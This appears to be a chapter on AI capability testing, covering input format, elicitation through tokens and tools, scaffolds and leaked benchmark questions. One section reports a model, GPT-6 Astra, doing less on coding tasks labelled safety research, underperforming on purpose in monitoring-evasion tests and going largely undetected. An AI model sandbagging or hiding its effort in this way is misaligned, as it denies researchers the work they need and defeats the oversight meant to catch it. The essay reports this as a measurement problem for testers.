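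Plain dials may be easier for models to read. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) had two AI systems read the clocks in 1,799 computer-generated images, and they agreed on 96% to 97% of the dials. This doesn't show that their readings were accurate, because image generators favour 10:10, and two systems with the same bias would often agree without examining the dials closely.

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) gave four models an even simpler task, reading identical eye charts and saying which way each symbol pointed. In their fast modes, GPT scored 97.0% and Gemini 43.0%. A slower reasoning mode raised Gemini's score by 21.4 points but lowered GPT's by 3.7. Claude, accessed through its API, scored 98.6% with the full instructions and 50.1% with a shorter version. Someone who used only the short version might have concluded that Claude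 could not see the symbols properly.

More complex pictures remain difficult for the newest models. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 questions about scientific images. The best model in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 64% of the questions correctly in all three attempts. Models often gave wrong answers even after inspecting the images at length. The questions can require scientific knowledge as well as good vision, so the score does not measure perception alone.

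### Perception is an ability too

Someone might object that the gaps are still real. Seeing is also an ability, and a person who sends a model a photograph of a gauge needs the right reading, whatever causes the wrong one. On this view, Wang and colleagues found that a real gap had been attributed to the wrong ability.

This is largely right, but what a test is called affects how people use its scores. A company that wants software to find patterns in spreadsheets, which already reach the model as text, might reject a model that would do the job well because it scored low on picture puzzles labeled "reasoning". A company that builds robots has good reason to worry about the same score. Developers also need to know whether to work on the model's vision or its reasoning.

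Wrong names for tasks can also inflate J. Suppose a model has a z-score of 1 on every task except those with pictures, where its z-score is −2. In a profile of six tasks, J is 1.12 if one task uses pictures and 1.50 if three do. If the tester calls those three "reasoning", "telling the time" and "science", the model appears to have three separate weaknesses when its only weakness is with pictures.

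The same argument applies to tokenization, because the tokenizer is part of the system and affects the answers users get to ordinary spelling questions. If a model miscounts the letters in a word but counts them correctly when the user puts separators between them, it still has a real weakness in ordinary use. But the weakness is in reading letters, so a profile that records it as an inability to count shows a gap that doesn't exist.

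### Testing the same task in several formats

To find out which ability is responsible for a low score, a tester can change the format without adding any information about the answer. A full procedure would look like this:

1. List everything the solver has to do besides using the ability in question, such as reading letters, locating objects or writing out a grid.
2. Prepare each question in at least two formats with the same content. A word can appear whole or with separate letters, and a grid can appear as a picture or as rows of symbols.
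3. Vary anything arbitrary, such as which number stands for which colour. If scores fall, the model was probably relying on a shortcut.
4. Test the reading step alone, for example by asking the solver to copy the grid or say where each hand of the clock points.
5. Give every format to people as well, with a different group for each format so that nobody sees a question twice.
6. Check that both sides can enter an answer they already know, so that the response format does not cause errors.
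7. Report a score for each format, under a name that describes what the task requires.

Researchers often skip the fifth step. Wang and colleagues expect people to find ARC puzzles far harder as rows of numbers, but Beger and colleagues note that nobody has tested people on ConceptARC in this format.

*FriendBench* (2026) shows why the format of a task matters. People and models judged whether two speakers were friends or strangers from a transcript, a sound recording or a video. Individual people did no better than chance with transcripts. They did best with video, the only format in which people's pooled judgement beat the best model. A tester would have concluded that AI was ahead from the transcripts alone, but that people were ahead from the videos alone.

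The ConceptARC scores can show how much is at stake. Suppose that people would average 40% on the number version, and that the standard deviation is 20 points in both formats. The z-score of o3 with tools then depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | o3 | People | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see pictures | 29.2% | 73% | −2.19 |
| Both see numbers | 75.6% | 40% (assumed) | 1.78 |
| Each has the more familiar format | 75.6% | 73% | 0.13 |

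The first two rows measure how well o3 handles picture puzzles and number puzzles. The third is the best estimate of its abstract reasoning, because both o3 and people work in a familiar format, but it still includes answers that o3 reached by unintended or incorrect rules. Excluding such answers lowers o3's score to about 55% and the human score to between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclear human rules were sound. With the same standard deviation, o3 would then be between 0 and 0.6 standard deviations behind people.

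## Prompts, tools and effort: getting the model's best performance

Giving o3 programming tools raised its score on the ConceptARC picture puzzles, although the model and the puzzles stayed the same. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, training and computing effort to bring out a model's best performance. When testers put little work into elicitation, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability, provided that luck, leaked answers or shortcuts have not inflated it.

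A tester can vary:

- the prompt, including the instructions and the required answer format
- worked examples, which show the model what a good answer looks like
- reasoning time, meaning how much text the model may write before it answers
- tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code
- the scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it memory, tools or a working routine
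- fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular kind of task

Researchers call such changes to a finished model post-training enhancements. In the best-known early example, Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that models solved many more multi-step problems if the prompt encouraged them to write out intermediate steps. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) describes how others then got similar gains without worked examples, or by combining several lines of reasoning. Developers have since trained models to reason this way by default, so a tester no longer has to ask for it.

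### Apple's puzzles

The fiercest dispute about elicitation began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes large enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that a tester can enlarge without changing the rules:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
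- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping into a single empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. Every reasoning model could solve the small puzzles, but accuracy fell to nearly 0% beyond some size, around eight disks for Tower of Hanoi. Near that size, the models also began to reason less, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. In Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, putting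 the solution method into the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Impossible puzzles and long answers

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. It pointed out that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, because the boat there held only three people and a boat of that size can't get more than five pairs across. Apple gave the models a score of zero for not solving these puzzles.

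This was a plain mistake, but it does not explain the whole collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed on the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen also argued that the answers were too long for the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so it first exceeds the limit at 13 disks. But most models had failed by nine disks, where the list needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this in the revised text and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one rerun, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". If that was common, some of the failures happened because models stopped early, not because they were unable to continue, but one quotation cannot show how common it was.

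Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct, though there were only a few trials. However, Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginning programmers, so the models may have remembered the program. The models Apple tested still failed when the prompt gave them the method, so their main difficulty was carrying it out rather than knowing it.

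A sudden fall in the score does not require a sudden change in ability. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a puzzle of L moves with probability pᴸ. With p = 0.99, the results for Tower of Hanoi are:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

In later research, Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and again found abrupt drops, often of more than 50%. They expected a model that really follows an algorithm to get worse gradually, so they took the drops as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But their paper includes the same formula, which predicts a steep drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes.

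A constant error rate per move cannot be the full explanation either. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong within 50 moves with 12. The larger puzzle seems to have made each move less reliable.

### Reruns with smaller steps and with tools

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. They infer that the puzzle's structure causes the failure. But splitting the task does not stop errors from accumulating over the 255 moves that eight disks require, so their result rules out the output limit without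 identifying the cause.

They also tried a more elaborate scaffold in which two copies of the model took turns, but it did worse. It struggled with four or more disks and often moved back and forth without making progress, so adding complexity to a scaffold does not always improve a model's performance.

On River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini handled as many as 100 pairs with a boat for four. A boat that size makes the puzzle easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, until everyone is across. Everyone stays with their own agent throughout, and moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings. The hardest puzzles for Gemini were much smaller, with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Still, the model wrote nearly 200 correct moves in a row, so length alone does not make a puzzle impossible for it.

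Other critics blamed the lack of tools. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, called the collapse an "agentic gap", caused by making models work in text alone. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, tested this by letting models write Python programs and running the programs for them. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1, with five attempts at each size:

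| Puzzle | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 7 disks | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 9 to 13 disks | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blocks World, 7 to 13 blocks | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Checker Jumping, 3 to 13 of each colour | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With Python, puzzle size stopped mattering, because a correct program works at any size. A scratchpad, which let the model save its notes and continue in a new answer, did not help with nine or more disks. Song and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 solved River Crossing with 7 to 13 pairs in four of five attempts. These successes should not count as evidence, because they say they kept Apple's boat sizes, which would make those puzzles impossible. Either the boat or the checking program must have been different.

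Checker Jumping is the most persistent failure. With three checkers of each colour, the puzzle can be solved in only 15 moves, so neither the output limit nor many small errors adding up explains the failure well. But Song and colleagues asked the models to write the program without first reasoning in writing, and all four models are now old. A short program that tries every sequence of legal moves would solve the puzzle, and a better prompt might have produced one.

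Apple's central observation therefore holds for the models of 2025, which could not reliably carry out a long procedure without tools, even when the procedure was known and they had room to spare. However, the River Crossing results beyond five pairs are not valid, and the failures do not show a fundamental barrier to reasoning. Later research has started to treat the puzzles as tests of execution. *LEAD* (2026), for example, puts the best strategy in the prompt and asks for both the move and the resulting position at each step, which separates choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks.

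In a capability profile, the Apple scores should be labelled something like "carrying out long procedures without tools". We don't know whether they show a gap between models and people, because Shojaee and colleagues compared the models only with one another. Many people would also make a mistake if they had to write down all 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi without touching a disk.

### How much larger budgets add

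The best recent measurements of elicitation come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five tests. When the text grew too long for a model to process at once, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. The models could submit up to 999 answers to each task. In half of the runs, they were told whether each answer was right.

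| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

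The gain depends on the starting limit. The software tests show little improvement because their usual limits were already high. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%. HealthBench's usual limit is tiny, yet all six models stopped improving within it. AISI suggests that extra effort helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

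These gains need some caution. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems, and the gain on them varied greatly between models. They also counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, so a model could get credit without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On HLE, the average gain was 8.3 points without feedback on whether each answer was right and 15.5 with it, and people would also score higher if they could keep guessing until they were told they were right.

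Better elicitation can raise or lower J, even though each low score is a lower bound on the model's ability. Suppose that people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on FrontierMath, HLE, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and that a model matches the human average on all four at the usual limits, so J is 0. Adding the average gains from the table raises J to 0.58, which means the usual limits had hidden the model's jaggedness. If the model had instead started 1.2 standard deviations behind the human average on FrontierMath and HLE, the same gains would have removed a false gap and lowered J from 0.60 to almost 0.

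A fixed token limit also affects long tasks more. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any AI agent needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person takes, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. Token use rose with that time, from thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute to millions for one that would take an hour. A test with a low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This could partly explain why studies of time horizons find that AI tends to fail at tasks that take people longer.

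When AISI raised the limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the length of task that the best models could complete with 80% reliability rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the higher limit also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

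Nobody knows in advance where such a curve will flatten. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau for any of seven models on two simulated networks. When McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on one of these networks, the curves for the oldest and the newest did flatten. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

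### When a model holds back

More tokens will not help if a model does not do its best. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks that the prompt described as safety research, and about 16% in matched tasks described as research on making AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference. The shortfall was associated with ethical doubts about the work. The model did not disclose that it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it.

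Because the tasks were matched, a lack of coding skill probably doesn't explain the difference. A profile that listed "safety research" as a separate ability would show a false gap. The shortfall is still real for someone who needs the research done, so the profile should record it under willingness or reliability.

A model can also hide a strength by underperforming on purpose. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did this without being caught in tests of whether it could evade monitoring. Much of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers pushed the model to behave that way, so it doesn't show how often the model does it. But OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which makes it harder for testers to spot such cases by reading that reasoning.

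A tester can look for unwillingness by giving the model the same tasks with different descriptions of their purpose. A difference in scores suggests that something other than ability is affecting them. Equal scores are weaker evidence, since the model might be holding back under every description. Open refusals are easier to handle, because the tester can count them separately instead of marking them as wrong answers.

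### Scaffolds that supply the answer

Elicitation can go too far. If a programmer builds a scaffold for Tower of Hanoi that already contains the solution program, the model only has to pass on the number of disks. The system will solve puzzles of any size, but the score will measure the programmer's knowledge. A general Python tool is different because the model has to write the program itself. Many scaffolds fall between these two, such as those that include hints a person worked out from the test's own puzzles. The scaffolds for the ARC-AGI-3 games raise the same problem.

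Two checks can show how much a scaffold contributes. A tester can run the scaffold with a much weaker model, and if the score hardly falls, the scaffold accounts for most of it. The tester can also try the scaffold on similar tasks that its builders never saw. A scaffold that brings out a general ability should help on those too.

Training on a test's format can have a similar effect. *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 304 models on a large set of Chinese-language tests. Specialised agent models averaged 74.8 on tool use and general commercial models averaged 62.4, although their overall averages were almost the same (69.1 and 69.4). Fang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to format. The agent models had been fine-tuned on the exact tool-calling format the tests required, while the commercial models lost points for wordy answers or for not calling a tool in the required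 form.

The format may therefore have distorted both profiles. The agent models score 5.7 points higher on tool use than their own overall average, which could be a false peak, and the commercial models score 7.0 points lower than theirs, which could be a false gap. But some of the difference may be real, because training on one way of calling tools could also teach a model when to use them. To find out, a tester could give both groups a format that neither had trained on, with clear instructions and a few examples.

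### Giving every domain the same chance

A fair profile requires equal elicitation effort in every domain. If a tester spends a month improving the scaffold for programming and ten minutes on the prompt for medical advice, the profile will partly reflect that difference in effort. The tester should decide before starting how many hours of work and what kinds of help to allow, and should develop prompts and scaffolds on practice tasks that do not count towards the score.

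Equal effort does not mean an equal number of tokens. The HealthBench scores levelled off within 16,000, while some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks needed 50 million. It makes more sense to apply the same stopping rule everywhere. The tester runs each test at several limits, plots the score against the number of tokens, and keeps raising the limit until the curve is nearly flat. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining slope as

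g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the number of percentage points that the score would gain from ten times as many tokens if it kept rising at the same rate. They treat a value below 1 as weak growth. If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 61.5% with 10 million, g is 1.5 / 0.301, or about 5, and the test should continue. If it scores 60.2% with 10 million, g is about 0.7 and the tester can stop.

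A flat curve shows that more tokens no longer help with that prompt and scaffold. A time limit, a cap on the number of steps, or a scaffold that summarises earlier work badly can also flatten it. Before reporting a gap, the tester should try at least one substantially different approach, such as adding a tool or worked examples. If several approaches level off at the same low score, the gap is probably real. If the money runs out first, the tester can report the score as "at least" that value and publish the curve.

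People in the human baseline need the same opportunities as the model. If the model can run Python, the baseline should come from people who can program and have a computer. If the model has to solve Tower of Hanoi in text alone, people should have to write out their moves without disks. They should have as much paper as they want, since the model can also refer back to what it has written. The tester should keep giving people more time until their scores level off, so that the model's best performance isn't compared with rushed human work. The tester should tell people whether an answer is right only if the model gets the same feedback.

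## Leaked test questions and training aimed at the test

Weak elicitation makes a score too low, but training can make it too high if the training data includes the test questions or very similar ones. This can happen by accident, because popular tests and their answers are on public websites and developers train on much of the public web.

### Memorised answers, near copies and practice

GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems released by OpenAI in 2021, includes one about James, who writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The solver has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. Training could help a model reach the answer, 624, in three ways:

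- The model saw this problem with its answer and memorised 624.
- It saw a near copy, such as a problem about someone who bakes three cakes for each of two neighbours twice a week.
- It practised on thousands of varied arithmetic problems and learned how to solve them.

Memorised answers and near copies both create false peaks, because the score is meant to measure how well the model handles problems it has not seen. Whether broad practice distorts a score is disputed. Practice is an accepted way for children to learn arithmetic, but an AI developer may choose the practice material based on what popular tests contain. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to coaching a high school student for the SAT, and count it among the reasons AI does better on tests than in real work.

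One reply is that developers could train models on every common task, which would make the models useful even if they coped badly with anything new. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, accept this as a valid objection to their own worries about near copies, but want developers to be open about such training. How much it distorts a capability profile depends largely on what the profile is meant to measure. After broad practice, a high GSM8k score is still a fair measure of school arithmetic, but it doesn't reliably show how well a model handles mathematical reasoning in general.

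### How much a leak adds

Suppose a share c of the questions has leaked and the model always answers those correctly. If it answers the others correctly with probability p, its observed score is

s = c + (1 − c) × p

With c = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the score is 65%. If people average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the leak raises the model's z-score from 0 to 1.5. A tester who knows c can recover the true accuracy:

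p = (s − c) / (1 − c)

If a model answers every leaked question correctly, a leak adds c × (1 − p) to its score, where c is the share of questions leaked and p is the model's true accuracy. The score therefore rises most in subjects where the model is weak. If 30% of the questions leaked in every subject, a subject with a true accuracy of 90% would rise to 93%, and one with 20% would rise to 44%, shrinking the difference between them from 70 points to 49. Equal leaks in all subjects thus make the model's abilities look more even than they are, while a leak in only one strong subject exaggerates its lead over the others.

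The correction assumes that the model remembers every leaked answer. If the model remembers only half of them and attempts the other questions as usual, it scores 57.5%, and the correction gives 39% instead of the true 50%. Scoring only the questions that didn't leak is safer, provided that the tester can tell which ones leaked and that the others are equally hard.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes figures that allow a rough correction for leaked questions. The model scored 86.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. To estimate how many answers it had memorised, Anthropic reran the test without search tools or extended reasoning, and the model scored 24.0%. Some of its long responses showed real deduction, though, and only 15.1% of the short ones were correct. If 15.1% of all the questions had leaked, the corrected score would be (86.9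 − 15.1) / 84.9, or 84.6%, so leaks would explain little of the result. But a model may remember more when it is allowed to reason, so the leaked share could be higher than 15.1%.

A model with web search can also find leaked answers during the test. When testing models on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up on a page about the test.

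### Searching the training data and asking for recitation

Developers usually look for leaks by searching the training data for long runs of text that also appear in the test. This misses near copies. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the public training data of Olmo 3, covering a 1% sample of the text from the first stage of training and everything from the later stages. They used software to find the passages closest in meaning to each test question, then used an AI model to identify which of them contained essentially the same problem.

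Researchers found near copies of test problems in Olmo's training data, covering every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and 76% of the problems in a test built from CodeForces programming contests. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these copies. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic test, even though Olmo's developers had filtered the data. The developers have since fixed this.

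The MBPP result also shows how hard it is to distinguish near copies of test questions from code that programmers ordinarily write. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which programmers do all the time, so a large collection of code would normally contain a near copy of it.

Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so they can instead give the model the beginning of a test question and see whether it continues word for word. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a continuation proves that the text was in the training data. They trained a model, found passages it could complete, deleted those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Near copies or shorter fragments had often remained in the data, and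 some passages, such as counting sequences, were predictable. With stricter deletion, the figure fell to about 1%.

A successful completion doesn't prove that the exact passage was in the training data, though a near copy is almost as bad for a tester. A failed completion proves even less, because a model can remember how to solve a problem without remembering its wording. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a programming benchmark, reports that leading models did not copy its reference solutions word for word, but cautions that this does not rule out contamination.

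### GSM1k: a matched new test

A tester can also write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers produced 2,108 problems without help from language models. The 1,205 that passed the checks formed a new set, GSM1k, which matched GSM8k in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

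Comparing a model's scores on GSM8k and the newer GSM1k works only if the two sets of problems are equally hard. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k or 4.36 from GSM1k. Two models whose training data dates from before GSM8k's release also did about equally well on both.

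Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text tended to drop further, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But they could also solve problems they had not memorised. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

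The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop from GSM8k to GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues lean towards thinking that these models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from leaks. The best models also scored over 95% on GSM8k, and by the formula, a leak of half the questions would add only 2.5 points at a true accuracy of 95%. The GSM1k results therefore show that leaks had barely inflated the leading models' scores, but they don't rule out leaks.

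### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a bug description and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass tests it can't see. The original fixes are public, and many AI developers train their models on these projects.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks as one of two reasons the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed. The hidden tests often required details that the task descriptions did not mention.

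The second reason is that test questions leak. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required an "edit_only" parameter that was not in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had added this parameter. Faulty questions can therefore help detect leaks, because a model that gives an answer nobody could work out from the question has probably seen the answer before.

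OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models over 15 rounds to find out what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some tasks or fixes. Gemini gave the fix for one task from a prompt that contained little more than the task's ID. These examples show that tasks had leaked, but OpenAI didn't publish a rate that would give a value for c.

Evidence from recall is also easy to overstate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* that each model they questioned showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks. But these signs include naming the right file, which someone who knows Django well might guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly named file paths up to 76% of the time for files in the benchmark and up to 53% for files outside it. Much of the 76% may therefore be informed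 guessing. Chen and colleagues also found that models recalled the fix itself or details of the tests on more than 18% of tasks, which is better evidence of memorisation.

The faulty tasks allow another rough check. If 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) are flawed, a model that solved only the benchmark's other 418 tasks would score 83.6%. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of that model's system card, reports a score of 93.9%, so the model must have passed at least 51 of the flawed tasks. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed the unstated requirements, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict.

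Anthropic still reports the test. *SWE Atlas* notes that the company leaves out tasks it flags for signs of memorisation. According to the summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the model kept its lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, however strict the filter was. A comparison between two models can still be valid when leaks inflate both scores.

### Disguising the code

Chen and colleagues also tested for leaks by disguising the tasks. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing how it behaved.

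| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Rewording the bug reports did not change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by only 2 points. Renaming alone lowered the three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. A tester who only paraphrased the questions would have missed most of the effect.

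Renaming might also make the code harder for anyone to follow, for example if it turns Django's "QuerySet" into "LedgerSuite". To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model's score stayed at 17.27%, or about 19 solved tasks. On the older tasks, disguising had cut the score by about a quarter. The same proportional drop here would be only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small.

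Even if the disguise is fair, the drop measures more than memorised fixes. Most of the extra steps the models took were spent finding their way around the code. A programmer who knows Django also works faster in it, and that knowledge is useful to anyone whose software is built on Django. The disguise therefore removes some real skill, though a narrower one than the test's name suggests.

GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of the tasks from before its training and 17.27% of those from after it, but the newer tasks may simply be harder. Without a human baseline or an older model that had seen neither set, a tester can't tell how much of the 30-point difference comes from leaks.

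### Leaks and harder tasks

*BenchChecker* (2026) removes the tasks it identifies as contaminated and scores the rest. The ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified lost up to 11.8% of their scores, enough to lower a score of 70% to about 62%. On tasks that take a person one to four hours, all ten lost more than 20%, while on shorter tasks they lost less than 10%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a harder test, the largest loss was 55.9%.

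*BenchChecker* interprets this as a sign that models rely more on memorisation as tasks get harder. But the same pattern would appear if easy and hard tasks had leaked equally often. Suppose 20% of both have leaked, a model solves every leaked task, and its true accuracy is 90% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. Its observed scores would be 92% and 52%. Removing the leaked tasks would lower the first score by 2% and the second by 23%, in relative terms. Either way, the leak makes long tasks look easier for AI than they are and hides part of a real weakness.

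A test with few leaked questions can still be flawed in other ways. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro because questioning models had revealed fewer and milder leaks there. Over eight months, the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

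### Inventing a method or remembering it

Leaks can also affect open-ended research tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new way of training AI. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access.

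Neither came close to matching SDPO's improvement. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but its method slowed training so much that the figure fell to 15% when adjusted for time. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

By the time Epoch finished its report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its own report, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memorisation.

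AI may have become better at inventing training methods, but these scores can't show that, because the task had changed from inventing a method to rebuilding one. Astra knew the method but still fell short of the original result, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. The leakage formula assumes that models always answer leaked questions correctly, so it would overcorrect on tasks like this. Epoch used a single paper, so it needs new ones to test each generation of models fairly.

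### Gaps that close only on the test

Developers can also train a model on the kind of question it is known to fail. Its score then rises, but it may still fail similar questions that nobody tests. This may have happened with counting the letters in "strawberry".

Spiesberger and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. They trained Olmo 3 on near copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves of the test. Its accuracy on True Detective, a separate test of solving mysteries, stayed at about 28%. In a second experiment, they mixed in near copies at the rate they estimated for real training data, which was about four near copies of each question per 10,000 examples. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without the copies.

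Keeping some questions secret would not have exposed this, because the secret questions became easier too. To detect it, a tester needs a different test of the same ability. Suppose a model has a z-score of 1 on three abilities and −2 on reasoning about stories, so J is 1.30. If training raises its score on the story test to 1 without improving the wider ability, J falls to 0 and the profile looks smooth. A second test of story reasoning would still give about −2.

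The evidence for such narrow gains is mixed. Guessing would score about 24% on True Detective, so the test may have been too hard for Olmo 3 to show any improvement. Training on near copies barely helped on ZebraLogic, and some combinations of changes lowered the score. Training on near copies of MBPP's exercises also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so some training aimed at a test teaches a broader skill. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting the score on a related test beside each main one, and choosing related tests on which the model scores well above chance.

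### Scores on fresh questions

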